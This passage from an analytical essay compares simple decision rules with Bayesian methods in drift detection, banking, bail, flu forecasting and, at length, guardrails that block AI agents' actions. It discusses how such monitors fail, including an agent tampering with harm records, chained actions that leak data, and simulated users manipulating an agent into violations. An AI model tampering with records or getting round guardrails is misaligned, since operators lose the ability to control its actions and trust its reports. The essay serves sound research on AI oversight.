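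Allowing every error rate from 0 to 100 percent solves this problem, but it doesn't help if the labels aren't independent. Suppose audit errors in normal operation arrive in bursts of four, while the overall rate stays at 2 percent. Two bursts close together are enough to push the CUSUM over its limit, so it would raise a false alarm roughly every 1,000 labels instead of every 77,000. Simple rules would also raise more false alarms. The rule that raises an alarm at six errors in a batch of 100 would go from one false alarm per 6,500 labels to one per 1,100.

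### Repairs and their price

The simplest safeguard is to check whether the model could plausibly have produced the data. Comparing 60 errors with the expected 40 takes one line of arithmetic and needs no alternative model. The operator can then tell that something is wrong with the model, but not what should replace it.

A tempered posterior gives the data less weight. The designer raises the likelihood to a power η between 0 and 1:

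posterior ∝ prior × likelihood^η.

With η at 1/4, four labels count as much as one did before, so a burst of four errors counts as a single error. The designer can estimate η from past batches. If the variance in errors per batch is four times what independent errors would produce, 1/4 is a reasonable choice. Using this value in the CUSUM makes false alarms rare again, but the monitor now takes about 1,000 labels to detect a rise to 6 percent. Most of that delay is unavoidable when errors come in bursts, because the labels carry less information than they seem to. But if errors are independent, the longer delay has no benefit, and the original CUSUM would have detected the rise in 240 labels.

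Tempering also leaves the order of the candidates unchanged. With 60 errors in 2,000 labels and η at 1/4, the odds fall from three million to one to about 42 to one, so the model is less overconfident but still wrongly favours "normal".

Robust Bayesian methods use a set of priors or models instead of one and examine the range of answers. Suppose an operator of Shiryaev's rule knows only that changes come between once per 1,000 labels and once per million. Labels that give a probability of 0.9 that a change has happened under the first assumption give less than 0.01 under the second. The range shows how much the answer depends on the prior, but the operator still has to decide whether to risk false alarms or a late response.

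A narrower fix is for the designer to give each user group a small prior probability, say 1 percent, of having an error rate far outside the usual range. The estimate for a group with a 15 percent error rate can then move away from the average once the group's labels provide enough evidence. However, a healthy group that has many errors by chance will look faulty more often.

### A claimed reconciliation

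*Free Energy Heuristics* (Bogdan, 2026), a preprint from June, argues that heuristics and Bayesian inference are the same computation when an agent doesn't know how reliable its evidence is. It contains two mathematical results and an experiment on language models.

The mathematics uses active inference, a theory from neuroscience in which an agent acts to minimise a quantity called expected free energy. Bogdan's agent looks at cues one at a time. The benefit of each cue is what the agent learns about the question, and the drawback is how much the agent's belief about its own reliability changes. The benefit shrinks with each further cue, so if the agent starts out uncertain enough about its reliability, the drawback eventually exceeds the benefit and the agent should stop. In simulations with 30 cues, the best stopping point fell from 30 cues to 5 as the agent's initial uncertainty grew.

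It is hard to see why an operator should accept that penalty, since learning that a sensor is unreliable is useful for deciding how much weight to give it. Bogdan acknowledges that judging the agent by expected utility instead of expected free energy "would dissolve" the result. The theorem therefore doesn't show that stopping early leads to fewer mistakes. It also depends partly on a definition, because Bogdan defines high uncertainty as the level at which the last cue's penalty exceeds its benefit. The printed formula for expected free energy adds the two kinds of learning with the same sign, but the next step counts one as a benefit and the other as a penalty.

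The second result is that Bogdan's agent and take-the-best always choose the same option if each cue, ordered from strongest to weakest, outweighs all the later ones combined. A cue's weight is the log odds of its validity v, ln(v / (1 − v)). Validities of 0.95, 0.80 and 0.65 give log odds of 2.94, 1.39 and 0.62, which satisfy the condition, so the first cue determines the choice even if the other two are also considered. If the first validity were 0.85, its log odds would be 1.73, and the two weaker cues together (2.01) could outweigh it.

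Bogdan notes that this condition does not involve uncertainty about reliability. The inequality was already known. Gigerenzer and Brighton list it as the "odds condition" from a 2006 paper. That paper proved that take-the-best is optimal under this condition if the cues are conditionally independent. This result links the heuristic to Bayesian inference, but it covers cases where the extra cues could not have changed the decision, so it can't explain why ignoring them would improve accuracy.

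Bogdan gave 45 questions to seven language models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o and five small or mid-sized open models. The instructions ranged from answering directly to reasoning in about 15 steps, and with five repetitions this produced 7,875 responses. Fourteen questions had a calculable answer. Bogdan considers the other 31 unanswerable, such as forecasts of unprecedented events and puzzles about invented concepts. For these, the only answer scored as correct was "cannot be determined".

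On those 31 questions, asking the models to reason lowered accuracy by 17.3 percentage points (95 percent credible interval 7.7 to 25.5). There was no such loss on the calculable questions. Bogdan registered the hypothesis and the criterion for success in advance, which makes a chance finding less likely. The effect was clearest in the more capable open models, weaker in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o, and absent or reversed in the two least capable models.

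The experiment is good evidence that a request for reasoning makes some models less likely to answer "cannot be determined", which matters to anyone who relies on a model to indicate when a question can't be answered. But a model that has just written 15 steps may commit to an answer simply because the request seems to call for one. The calculable questions can't rule this out, because "cannot be determined" was never the right answer to them.

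The link to the theorem is even weaker. Bogdan treats each reasoning step as a new cue, although a model that reasons for longer about the same question receives no new evidence. The plan was to sort the questions by the models' measured uncertainty, but the final analysis sorted them by type. Many of the forecasts, such as whether trade within Africa will exceed 30 percent of the continent's total by 2030, will also have a definite outcome. A forecaster could give a useful probability today, but the experiment would score any committed answer as wrong. To test whether ignoring evidence improves accuracy, an experimenter would have to vary how much evidence the models receive and score their forecasts against what happens.

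## What do banking, bail decisions and epidemic forecasting show about simple rules?

Records of bank failures allow a more direct test of whether ignoring evidence improves accuracy. An analyst can fit several rules to data from before a crisis, vary how much data each rule gets, and compare the predictions with which banks failed. Court records and flu statistics allow similar comparisons.

### Predicting which banks would fail

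A bank's capital is the money its owners lose before its creditors lose anything. Regulators compare it with the bank's assets in two ways. The leverage ratio divides capital by total assets. The risk-weighted ratio counts safer assets at less than their full value, so a bank with many safe loans needs less capital.

In *The dog and the frisbee*, a Bank of England speech, Haldane and Madouros (2012) compared the leverage ratio with the risk-weighted ratio for about 100 banks with more than $100 billion each in assets at the end of 2006. In the crisis that followed, 37 of the banks failed or needed government intervention. Those 37 had leverage ratios 1.2 percentage points lower on average than the survivors. In a logistic regression, each extra percentage point on the leverage ratio was associated with about 31 percent lower odds of failure, while the risk-weighted ratio had no statistically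 significant relation to failure.

The leverage ratio outperformed a measure based on a few crude risk weights, not a large statistical model. Haldane and Madouros object to rules that rely on banks' internal models, which can contain thousands of estimated numbers. But Aikman, Galesic and colleagues (2021), in *Taking uncertainty seriously*, point out that banks still reported their 2006 risk-weighted ratios under Basel I, the 1988 international agreement, which had only a few fixed weights.

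The ranking reversed among 8,500 mostly small US banks, of which 442 failed. The risk-weighted ratio predicted failure, but the leverage ratio by itself did not. Haldane and Madouros suggest that small banks' risks may be easier to weight. Alternatively, the minimum leverage ratio that US banks already had to meet may have pushed them towards riskier assets.

Haldane and Madouros also varied the amount of data. Their full model used five measures of a US bank's health: capital, asset quality, management, earnings and liquidity. They fitted it to random samples of banks, predicted failures among about 4,300 others, and repeated this 10,000 times for each sample size. With samples of 100 banks, the full model had a larger squared error than any model with a single measure, and a larger error than giving every bank the same probability of failure. With 1,000 banks, its error was smaller than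 the constant probability's but still larger than that of a model that used liquidity alone.

The full model was an ordinary logistic regression that had to estimate six coefficients from a sample of 100 banks, with about five failures on average. It had no prior to keep its estimates near reasonable values, so high variance probably caused its poor result. Squared error also makes the constant probability look more useful than it is. The error is low because only 5 percent of banks failed, but a constant probability doesn't help a supervisor choose which bank to inspect.

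Haldane and Madouros also ran a test that is closer to monitoring a changing system. They estimated the daily loss that a portfolio of shares should exceed only 5 percent of the time, and checked the estimates against data from 2005 to 2012, which includes the financial crisis. The simple model averaged past price movements with a discount factor of 0.94, so each day counted 6 percent less than the day after it. The more complex model, a GARCH model, estimated from the data how volatility persists. The two did about equally well for two or three shares, but the simple model did better as the portfolio grew and the GARCH model had more relationships to estimate.

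### A fast-and-frugal tree

A fast-and-frugal tree asks a few yes-or-no questions in a fixed order, and at least one answer to each question leads directly to a decision. Aikman and colleagues built a tree that gives vulnerable banks a red flag, using data on 116 large banks in 25 countries. Of those banks, 42 failed between 2007 and 2009.

1. Is the leverage ratio below 4.1 percent? If yes, red flag. If no, go on.
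2. Is the bank's stock-market value below 16.8 percent of its risk-weighted assets? If yes, red flag. If no, go on.
3. Does the bank have less than $177 billion of wholesale funding, which is money from other institutions and markets that can leave quickly? If yes, green flag. If no, go on.
4. Are its loans less than 1.4 times its deposits? If yes, green flag. If no, red flag.

The Swiss bank UBS had a leverage ratio of 1.7 percent at the end of 2006, so it gets a red flag at the first question. Its answers to the second and fourth questions would have looked healthy, and in a regression they could have offset the low leverage ratio. UBS later needed large-scale state support. The tree misses the US bank Wachovia, which passes the first two questions, has too much wholesale funding for a green flag at the third, and gets a green flag at the fourth with a ratio of 1.21. Subprime mortgages,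 which none of the questions covers, were partly responsible for Wachovia's downfall.

Across the whole data set, the tree flagged 82 percent of the banks that failed and 50 percent of those that survived. The leverage ratio alone flagged 74 and 35 percent. With 42 failures and 74 survivors, the tree therefore catches about three more failures and raises 11 more false alarms. It is the better choice only if a miss is more than about 3.3 times as bad as a false alarm. This threshold depends heavily on how common failures are. If only 1 percent of cases were harmful, as might happen with the outputs of an AI system, a miss would have to be more than about 186 times as bad.

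Aikman and colleagues also used an algorithm to build trees, and compared them with a logistic regression that used the same three or four measures. They fitted both methods to a random 70 percent of the banks, tested them on the rest, and repeated this 1,000 times. The regression did better when wholesale funding was among the measures, and the algorithm's trees tended to do better without it. The tree built by hand did slightly better than the algorithm's.

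A regression with four inputs has few coefficients to get wrong, so this test compared two fairly simple methods. The test banks had also gone through the same crisis as the training banks, and the researchers had picked the measures after looking at all the banks, so both methods would probably do worse in the next crisis. The two bank studies are not independent evidence, because Haldane and Madouros drew on early results from the same research project. The 2014 version of the paper by Aikman and colleagues reached the same main conclusions as the later version.

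### Setting capital from a short memory

Aikman and colleagues also simulated how much capital a bank would hold against loans to companies under three rules. Basel I requires £8 for every £100 lent. The standardised approach of its successor, Basel II, requires between £1.60 and £12, depending on the borrower's credit rating. Under the third rule, the bank uses the last five years of data to estimate the probability of default for each rating. A formula then sets capital at a level that losses should exceed only once in 1,000 years.

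The researchers built artificial histories from ten-year stretches of real default records between 1920 and 2011, so that defaults still came in clusters. For a typical UK bank's loans, losses exceeded the capital required by the estimated rule in 1 percent of years, ten times the intended rate, but never exceeded the capital required by either simple rule. The simple rules required more capital, which could by itself explain the difference, but the standardised approach still did better after the researchers scaled its capital down to the same average amount.

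The estimated rule did badly because five years with few defaults brought its estimates close to zero before defaults rose again. It did better on the riskiest loans, which default regularly. Its capital for those loans fell short in 6.4 percent of years, against 18.7 percent for the standardised approach and 30 percent for Basel I, but it required two to three times as much capital.

Two changes improved the estimated rule. With about 20 years of data, it reached its intended failure rate, though Aikman and colleagues warn that a rule using so long a history would adapt slowly to a lasting change. Separately, a floor that kept each estimate from falling below half its historical average eliminated the shortfalls on all but the riskiest loans, generally with less capital than the standardised approach required.

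An AI monitor that estimates an error rate from its last 100 audit labels has the same weakness, because its estimate is zero after 100 correct outputs. A Bayesian monitor would be less vulnerable. If its prior counts as much as 20 earlier labels with one error among them, its estimate would be 1/120, or 0.8 percent. The simulation is strong evidence against estimating the probability of a rare event from a short window with no prior and no floor, but not against Bayesian estimates in general.

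### A checklist for bail

Unlike the bank studies, the next comparison gave the complex rivals plenty of data. Jung, Concannon and colleagues (2017), in *Simple Rules for Complex Decisions*, propose a way to turn records into a checklist, called select-regress-and-round:

1. Select a few features that together predict the outcome well, adding one at a time.
2. Fit a logistic regression to those features with a penalty on large weights (a method known as the lasso).
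3. Rescale the weights so that the largest is a small whole number, such as 3, and round the others.

If the regression gives weights of 1.2, 0.7 and −0.3, rescaling turns them into 3, 1.75 and −0.75, and rounding then gives 3, 2 and −1. Anyone can add up the score without a computer.

Jung and colleagues first applied this to US judges' decisions on whether to release a defendant before trial without bail. They used two features that experts already knew to be predictive, age and missed court dates, and scored each on a scale up to 10. Age adds from 0 points (51 and over) to 8 points (18 to 20), and missed court dates add from 0 to 10. Under the rule, anyone who scores below 10.5 goes free without bail. A 23-year-old who has missed one court date scores 6 + 6 = 12 and has to post bail, while a 35-year-old who has missed two scores 2 + 8 = 10 and goes free.

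The data covered 165,000 nonviolent cases from 2010 to 2015. Judges released 69 percent of defendants without bail, and 13.3 percent of all defendants later missed a court date. The researchers estimated that the checklist would release 84 percent without bail, halving the number who face bail, and that 13.6 percent of all defendants would miss a date. A random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, did almost exactly as well as the checklist despite using 64 features.

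The 13.6 percent is partly a guess, because nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released. Jung and colleagues used a statistical model to fill in the outcomes wherever the checklist and the judge disagreed. They then tested how much the result would change if judges had relied on an unrecorded fact. An unrecorded fact that doubled the odds of release, and could halve or double the odds of missing court, typically shifted the estimate by half a percentage point. An operator who blocks an AI system's action likewise can't observe what the action would have done.

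### Twenty-two more decisions

Jung and colleagues repeated the comparison on 22 public data sets, with tasks such as telling malignant cells from benign ones. They measured accuracy by the AUC, the chance that a rule scores a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. Checklists with at most five features and weights from −3 to 3 averaged 87 percent, matching logistic regression and the lasso, which used all the features (38 on average). Random forests reached 92 percent.

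An optimisation program searched for up to six hours per model to find the best whole-number weights. Its average classification accuracy was 86 percent, the same as that of the checklists, so better rounding would not have closed the gap.

To explain why so little accuracy is lost, Jung and colleagues treat simplification as random noise added to a good score. If the scores of positive and negative cases both follow normal distributions with the same variance, then

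AUC of the checklist = Φ( Φ⁻¹(AUC of the full model) / √(1 + γ) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and γ is the variance of the noise divided by the variance of the scores within each class. Starting from 92 percent, noise as large as the scores' own variation (γ = 1) lowers the AUC only to 84 percent. The observed 87 percent corresponds to a γ of about 0.56.

However, the AUC averages over all thresholds, and most monitors can use only strict ones. Under the same assumptions, at a threshold that flags 1 percent of harmless cases, a model with an AUC of 92 percent catches 37 percent of harmful cases, while a checklist with an AUC of 87 percent catches 23 percent. An operator with enough data to train a random forest would lose more than a third of its detections by using the checklist instead.

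### Repeating the latest flu figure

Jung and colleagues divided their cases at random, so they did not test the rules under changing conditions. Flu forecasts have to work under such conditions, because an epidemic can grow or fade within weeks. Google Flu Trends estimated current flu activity from what people searched for. In 2022, Katsikopoulos and colleagues compared it with a rule that repeats the latest observed figure. Fabi and Hagendorff (2022), in *Why we need biased AI*, cite this work as a case in which a simple heuristic outperformed a more complex method, and argue that models that depend on large amounts of past data can adapt too slowly when the future differs from the past.

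The two methods also used different information. Google's service inferred the current level of flu from searches, while the simple rule started from a recent count of actual cases. A complex model with access to both might well have done better than either. The comparison is therefore clearer evidence for using recent, direct measurements than for using simple rules. The equivalent for an AI operator is to measure the error rate with audit labels instead of inferring it from changes in the inputs.

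Using the latest figure as the forecast also works well only if that figure is precise. National flu statistics may be precise enough, but figures from a small audit sample are not. Suppose an error rate near 5 percent moves up or down at random by about 0.3 percentage points a week. If each weekly figure has a sampling error of only 0.05 points, the latest figure typically misses next week's rate by 0.30 points, and the average of the last eight weeks misses it by 0.54. With 100 audit labels a week, the sampling error is about 2.2 points, so the latest figure typically misses by 2.2 points and the eight-week average by only 0.94.

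### Risks that offset one another

In the Bank of England blog post *The Dog and the Boomerang*, Noss and Murphy reply to Haldane that simple rules miss some risks altogether. Their example is a portfolio of interest-rate contracts. One contract gains £50,000 if the two-year interest rate rises by a certain amount, and another loses £48,000 if the three-year rate rises by the same amount. If both rates rise or fall by that amount, the bank gains or loses only £2,000.

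One simple rule would ignore the offset and treat the full £98,000 as at risk. The regulators' rule at the time similarly ignored offsets and set capital as a fixed percentage of the contracts' total face value. It required an enormous amount of capital for portfolios that had never suffered a material loss. Another simple rule would count only the £2,000 left after the offset, but the bank would lose £48,000 if the three-year rate rose while the two-year rate stayed the same.

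The regulators' replacement groups exposures into three ranges of maturity and allows partial offsets between them. Noss and Murphy consider this about as complex as the problem requires. Their post uses a hypothetical portfolio and doesn't test either rule on actual losses, but the argument is still good because more data can't fix a rule that ignores how risks combine. Similarly, an AI agent may have good reasons to read a customer database and to send an email outside the company, but doing one after the other could leak the data. A rule that judges each action separately can prevent this only by always blocking at least one of them.

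### Which rules are easier to game?

The financial sources disagree about whether simple rules are harder to game. Kwak (2012), commenting on the speech by Haldane and Madouros, reports that supporters of simple rules consider them "tougher to game". Noss and Murphy largely agree, listing resistance to market adaptation among the advantages of simple rules and acknowledging that banks exploited loopholes in Basel II. Haldane and Madouros say that the detailed risk weights offered "near-limitless scope for arbitrage".

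The objection to simple rules comes from the same speech. If a regulator limits only the leverage ratio, a bank can meet the limit and still swap safe assets for risky ones. The ratio then loses its value as a warning. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to aim for it. Aikman and colleagues describe a similar worry about Basel I, which required the same capital for every mortgage and so gave banks a reason to keep the riskiest ones.

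Some of the data fit this account. The leverage ratio was a weaker predictor among US banks, which already faced a limit on it. In the regression on 8,500 US banks, those with higher leverage ratios were more likely to fail than others with the same risk-weighted ratio. A shift into riskier assets would explain this, but Haldane and Madouros can't rule out the other explanation, that small banks' risks are easier to weight. The simulation of capital rules leaves out gaming of either kind.

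Simple and complex rules can be gamed in different ways. A limit on an AI product's error rate that counts every error equally gives the product team a reason to take on valuable but dangerous tasks. Weighting errors by severity removes that reason, but a team that supplies its own severity estimates can set them too low. Haldane and Madouros recommend giving the leverage ratio and the risk-weighted ratio equal standing, so that a bank has to satisfy both. A monitoring team could likewise limit both the unweighted and the severity-weighted error rates.

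### From single predictions to alarms

The studies differ in how strong the complex rival was and in whether conditions changed between fitting and testing.

| Test | Complex rival | Bayesian? | Regularised? | Changing conditions? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haldane and Madouros, US bank failures | Regression on five measures | No | No | No |
| Haldane and Madouros, share portfolios | GARCH model | No | None reported | Yes |
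| Aikman and colleagues, capital rules | Default rates from five years of data | No | Only with the floor | Yes, defaults in clusters |
| Aikman and colleagues, trees | Regression on three or four measures | No | Little need | No, one crisis |
| Jung and colleagues, bail | Random forest | No | Yes, by averaging | No |
| Jung and colleagues, 22 data sets | Lasso and random forest | No | Yes | No |
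| Katsikopoulos and colleagues, flu | Google Flu Trends | No | Unclear | Yes |

Of the methods tested, the lasso is the closest to a Bayesian model, because its penalty works like a prior that favours small weights. It performed about as well as the checklists. The random forest matched the simple rules on bail decisions and beat them on the 22 data sets. Simple rules clearly did better only against models with little regularisation or when conditions were changing. None of the tests compares a simple rule with a well-regularised model under changing conditions, which is the comparison an AI operator most needs.

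Most of these rules are also applied only once to each case, whereas a monitor runs repeatedly, so its false alarms add up, as they did from token to token in Itkin's data. None of these studies measured detection delay, so they give no reason to replace a CUSUM with a checklist.

Trees and checklists are better suited to choosing a response once an alarm has gone off. At the online shop whose drift alert had three possible causes, an engineer using a tree could first check whether the pipeline logs show a changed data format and, if so, repair the pipeline. If not, the engineer would check whether a marketing campaign is running and, if so, wait. Otherwise, the engineer would check whether accuracy on recent audit labels has fallen and, if so, retrain the model. The team could test such a tree on its past alerts, since each one, like each bank or defendant, is a single case with a known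 outcome.

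## Can a Bayesian estimate of harm decide which actions of an AI agent to block?

The rules described so far mostly assess an AI system by its record. A guardrail has to assess a single action before the agent carries it out, and one bad action, such as deleting the wrong database, may be impossible to undo. A guardrail that uses probabilities must estimate the harm from an action the agent may never have taken before.

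Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, propose estimating harm from a posterior over theories. Each theory is a complete probability model of the agent's world that gives a probability for each observation and a probability of harm for each action. The guardrail starts from a prior over theories, updates it with everything the agent observes, and blocks an action if the theories that remain plausible predict too much harm. The designer doesn't have to list forbidden actions in advance, but does have to supply data informative about harm. Bengio and colleagues leave producing such data to future work.

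### From a posterior to a decision

Suppose an agent that tidies a company's servers is about to delete a folder of old files. Most likely, nothing uses the folder, but a billing program may sometimes read it, or the folder may hold the only copy of some records. The operator's limit on the probability of harm is 0.05.

| Theory | Posterior | Probability of harm | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing uses the folder | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.009 |
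| A billing program sometimes reads it | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.016 |
| It holds the only copy of some records | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.018 |

The posterior-average rule adds up the products and compares the sum with the limit. The sum is 0.043, which is below the limit, so the guardrail allows the deletion. If the posterior is right, this sum is the correct probability to compare with the limit from the single-decision formula, c_F / (c_F + c_M). The formula gives a limit of 0.05 when the harm is 19 times as bad as blocking a harmless action.

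An average over theories can give a low probability of harm even when one theory predicts harm, if a theory that predicts no harm is more probable. Bengio and colleagues therefore derive two more cautious rules, which use the probability of harm under a single worrying theory.

The independent-data rule (their Proposition 3.3) picks the theory with the largest product and uses that theory's probability of harm. In the example, this is the only-copy theory, which gives a probability of 0.90, so the guardrail blocks the deletion.

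The credible-set rule (Proposition 4.5) ranks the theories from most to least probable. It keeps a theory if its posterior is at least α times the combined posterior of that theory and all those ranked above it, where α is a number between 0 and 1 that the operator chooses. The guardrail then blocks the action if any kept theory predicts harm above the limit.

- With α at 0.05, the billing theory needs a posterior of 0.05 × 0.98 = 0.049 and has 0.08, so it stays. The only-copy theory needs 0.05 and has 0.02, so it drops out. The worst remaining probability of harm is 0.20, and the guardrail blocks the deletion.
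- With α at 0.1, the billing theory needs 0.098 and drops out as well. The worst remaining probability is 0.01, and the guardrail allows the deletion.

If the posterior is right, and a wrongly blocked action counts as a loss of 1 and a harm as a loss of 19, then allowing the deletion has an expected loss of 0.82 and blocking it 0.96. The credible-set rule blocks it anyway, but provides a guarantee that holds whichever of the theories is true.

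### What the promise rests on

The independent-data rule assumes that observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution. As such data accumulate, the posterior probability of the true theory approaches 1. Once the true theory is the most probable, any theory with a larger product of posterior probability and predicted harm must predict more harm than the true theory does, so the guardrail no longer underestimates the harm. The proof doesn't show how much data this takes. The independence assumption also fails if the agent changes its behaviour in response to what it sees.

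The credible-set rule drops the assumption of independence. Its proof uses the reciprocal of the true theory's posterior. Averaged over the data that the true theory produces, this quantity never increases from one step to the next. By a result called Ville's inequality, it therefore has at most a chance δ of ever reaching 1/δ times its starting value. So with probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior of the true theory never falls below δ times its prior. If

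α < δ × (prior probability of the true theory),

then with the same probability the true theory stays in the set at every step, and the highest harm probability in the set is at least the true one. Because this covers all steps together, the guardrail can check every action without the build-up of errors that repeated threshold tests suffer from.

In the example, a stronger promise requires a smaller α, which can let more theories into the set. If the three theories start with equal priors of 1/3, an α of 0.05 requires δ to exceed 0.15, so the promise holds with a confidence of just under 85 percent. With α at 0.1, the confidence falls to just under 70 percent. For 95 percent, α has to be below 0.0167. The only-copy theory then enters the set, and the guardrail acts on a probability of 0.90. Bengio and colleagues also prove a weaker bound that doesn't need α. It divides the largest product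 by δ times the prior, which here gives 0.018 / (0.05 / 3) = 1.08. This is useless as an upper limit because a probability can't exceed 1.

Above all, the true theory must have a positive prior probability. If it is not among the candidates, the posterior can concentrate on a wrong theory, as it did when the error rate of 3 percent lay between two candidates. Even the most pessimistic candidate may then predict too little harm. A designer can make this less likely by adding theories, but each addition leaves less prior probability for the others. With 1,000 equally likely theories, a confidence of 95 percent requires α to be below 0.00005, so a theory with a posterior of one in 20,000 can be enough to block an action. Some of these theories may predict harm from safe actions, and the guardrail will keep blocking those actions until other evidence makes the theories less probable.

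The data contain recorded harm, which may differ from actual harm. One theory may describe when harm occurs and another when the system records it. While the recording works, both theories predict the same data, so no amount of that data can distinguish them. A small α makes both likely to stay in the set, so the guardrail can block the first attempt to tamper with the records if the theory of actual harm counts tampering as harmful.

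### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested the rules on a bandit, a standard problem in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options ("arms") with unknown rewards. This one has 10 arms, each described by 10 features that are on or off. A hidden list determines which features earn a reward, and an arm's average reward is the number of those features that it has on. Each pull adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1. If a single reward exceeds a threshold, the bandit explodes and the episode ends. The agent favours arms that it expects to give high rewards, but those arms are also more likely to exceed the threshold.

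The researchers ran 10,000 episodes of up to 25 pulls each. Before each pull, a guardrail rejects the arms whose estimated probability of an explosion is above the limit. If it rejects all ten arms, the episode ends. One guardrail, used as a benchmark, is given the true probabilities instead of estimating them.

| Guardrail | Explosions | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| True probabilities | Almost none at low limits, many at a limit of 0.1 | Generally higher than with the posterior average |
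| Posterior average | None at low limits, many at higher ones | Generally lower than with the true probabilities |
| Credible set, α near 0 | Few | Low, because it rejects almost every arm |
| Credible set, middling α | Similar to the posterior average, sometimes more and sometimes fewer | Similar to the posterior average, sometimes lower |
| Credible set, α near 1 | Many | Higher up to a point, then lower as explosions cut episodes short |
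| Independent data | Few, as with a low α | Low, as with a low α |

Even the guardrail with the true probabilities let many explosions through at a limit of 0.1, because the limit applies to each pull separately. Over 25 pulls with a 10 percent risk each, the chance of at least one explosion is 93 percent. An operator who wants a total risk of 5 percent over 25 actions has to set the limit at about 0.2 percent per action.

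The credible-set rule's guarantee was weak at most values of α. There are 1,024 possible hidden lists, all equally likely at the start, so 95 percent confidence requires α to be below 0.00005, where the guardrail rejects almost everything. Above about 0.001, the theory gives no guarantee. In practice the rule overestimated the risk far more often than the theory required, but when α was high, the overestimates were mostly for the less dangerous arms. For arms with a true risk of 50 percent, a guardrail with a high α usually underestimated the risk.

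The experiment also favours Bayesian methods, because every guardrail is given the way rewards arise and the true list is always among the candidates. It includes no simple rule for comparison, such as never pulling an arm with more than three features on. Before any rewards are observed, an arm with three features on has about a 2.3 percent chance of exploding on a pull, compared with about 14 percent for an arm with five. But the rule does not adjust to observed rewards. In one case out of eight, all three features pay, and the arm explodes on 13 percent of pulls. An agent that pulled the same three-feature arm 25 times would cause an explosion in about 26 percent of episodes. A Bayesian guardrail could infer from a few high rewards that the arm is dangerous, but only a direct test would show how much reward and safety this learning adds.

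### A predictor without goals

Nobody can compute an exact posterior over theories of the real world, so a neural network would have to approximate it, and the operator would need a reason to trust that network. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) addresses one part of this problem, the risk that the network might develop its own goals and distort its estimates to achieve them.

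The Scientist AI design trains a predictor to approximate the posterior probability of statements in ordinary language. Before training, a separate process labels most text as "this person claimed X" and treats X itself as fact only if it is a direct measurement, the output of a computation or a proven statement. The predictor then has to estimate whether the claims are true instead of imitating the people who made them. Training also never rewards the predictor for what happens after someone uses its predictions.

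The guardrail uses the predictor to estimate the probability of harm, p, if the system releases an output and if it withholds the output. The guardrail withholds the output if releasing it would raise the log odds of harm, ln(p / (1 − p)), by at least a set amount. This comparison isolates the effect of the output, which is useful when someone is already at high risk for other reasons.

Log odds are a questionable scale for this purpose, however. An output that raises the probability of harm from 0.1 to 0.2 percent raises the log odds by 0.69, while one that raises it from 20 to 30 percent raises them by only 0.54. A guardrail with a limit of 0.6 would block the first output and release the second, which adds 100 times as much expected harm. The rule also uses the predictor's overall probability, which approximates the posterior average. An improbable theory that predicts harm can therefore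 have little effect on the average, as it did for the folder of old files, and the rule can miss the danger unless the operator sets a low limit.

The main theorem of Bengio and colleagues concerns the predictor's training. They call a predictor dangerous if using it, with the guardrail in place, raises the log odds of a specified harm beyond a limit for the whole system. The theorem states that

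probability that training produces a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among randomly initialised ones with about the same training loss. C is the largest factor by which training can increase that share. They argue that R should be small because serious harm takes many coordinated misjudgements, and that C should be small because nothing in the training rewards harmful outcomes.

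Bengio and colleagues illustrate the size of R with a chatbot that gradually harms 100 users, which requires the guardrail to misjudge 100 messages to each of them. If 1 percent of predictors make any given misjudgement, and misjudgements are independent, the share of predictors that make all 10,000 is 10^−20,000. This number is only an illustration, and their theorem doesn't assume independence. In practice, one network's mistakes tend to have common causes. A single blind spot, such as one for slow flattery, could produce all 10,000 misjudgements. If one predictor in a million had that blind spot, the share would be about one in a million instead of 10^−20,000.

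Bengio and colleagues state that their theorem doesn't cover misuse, harm from honest mistakes that a predictor makes because it has too little data or computing power, attacks through manipulated questions, or the safety of agents built on top of the predictor. Safety is relative to the posterior, so the theorem gives no protection against a hazard that the data don't reveal. The theorem also requires a correct model of the world to be among the candidates. Bengio and colleagues consider this plausible because their candidates include computer programs of any length, which can express every known scientific model. They concede that neither C nor R is directly computable.

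Releases that are each acceptable can also add up to an unacceptable risk. If 20 releases each raise the log odds of harm by 0.1 and the effects simply add, a probability of 1 in 1,000 becomes about 7 in 1,000. Bengio and colleagues treat the acceptability of the total as a separate condition that a designer has to check or assume. Their paper sets out a research programme. It contains no experiment and no finished method for labelling the data, so an operator could not install the guardrail today.

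### Checks written in code

Many harmful actions by today's agents are much easier to recognise. For example, an airline's customer-service agent should not cancel a ticket for someone who doesn't own it, and a program can check the owner before the cancellation goes through. Hong, She and colleagues (2026) call such checks symbolic guardrails in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*. They studied how many safety and security requirements these checks can enforce and how they affect an agent's usefulness.

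The 126 requirements covered three kinds of agent: airline customer service, an in-car voice assistant and an assistant for medical records. Code could enforce 93 of them, or 74 percent. For 88 of those 93, simple measures were enough, such as checking a command's arguments, requiring a fixed format or asking the user to confirm. The other five needed more elaborate methods that track the order of actions or the flow of information.

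The researchers then ran the agents with and without the checks. The table shows the results for the language model GPT-5. A violation means that the agent broke at least one requirement that code could have enforced. The agent had the full list of requirements in its instructions.

| Agent | Requirements that code can enforce | Tasks with a violation, no checks | Task success, without and with checks |
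|---|---|---|---|
| Airline service | 42 of 51 | 20% | 68% and 70% |
| In-car assistant | 17 of 18 | 21% | 59% and 72% |
| Medical records | 34 of 57 | 23% | 59% and 67% |

The airline agent committed violations in 52 percent of tasks with the older GPT-4o. When simulated users tried to manipulate the medical agent, GPT-5's violation rate rose to 62 percent, and to 78 percent when the agent had only general-purpose commands. With the checks in place, violations fell to zero in every case.

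The zeros are guaranteed because the same code that blocks violations also counts them. It is more informative that the checks did not reduce task success. The gains for the in-car and medical agents were statistically significant, while the gain for the airline agent could be due to chance. Based on the run records, Hong and colleagues plausibly attribute the gains to the error messages, which tell a blocked agent why its action failed so that it can try a permitted alternative.

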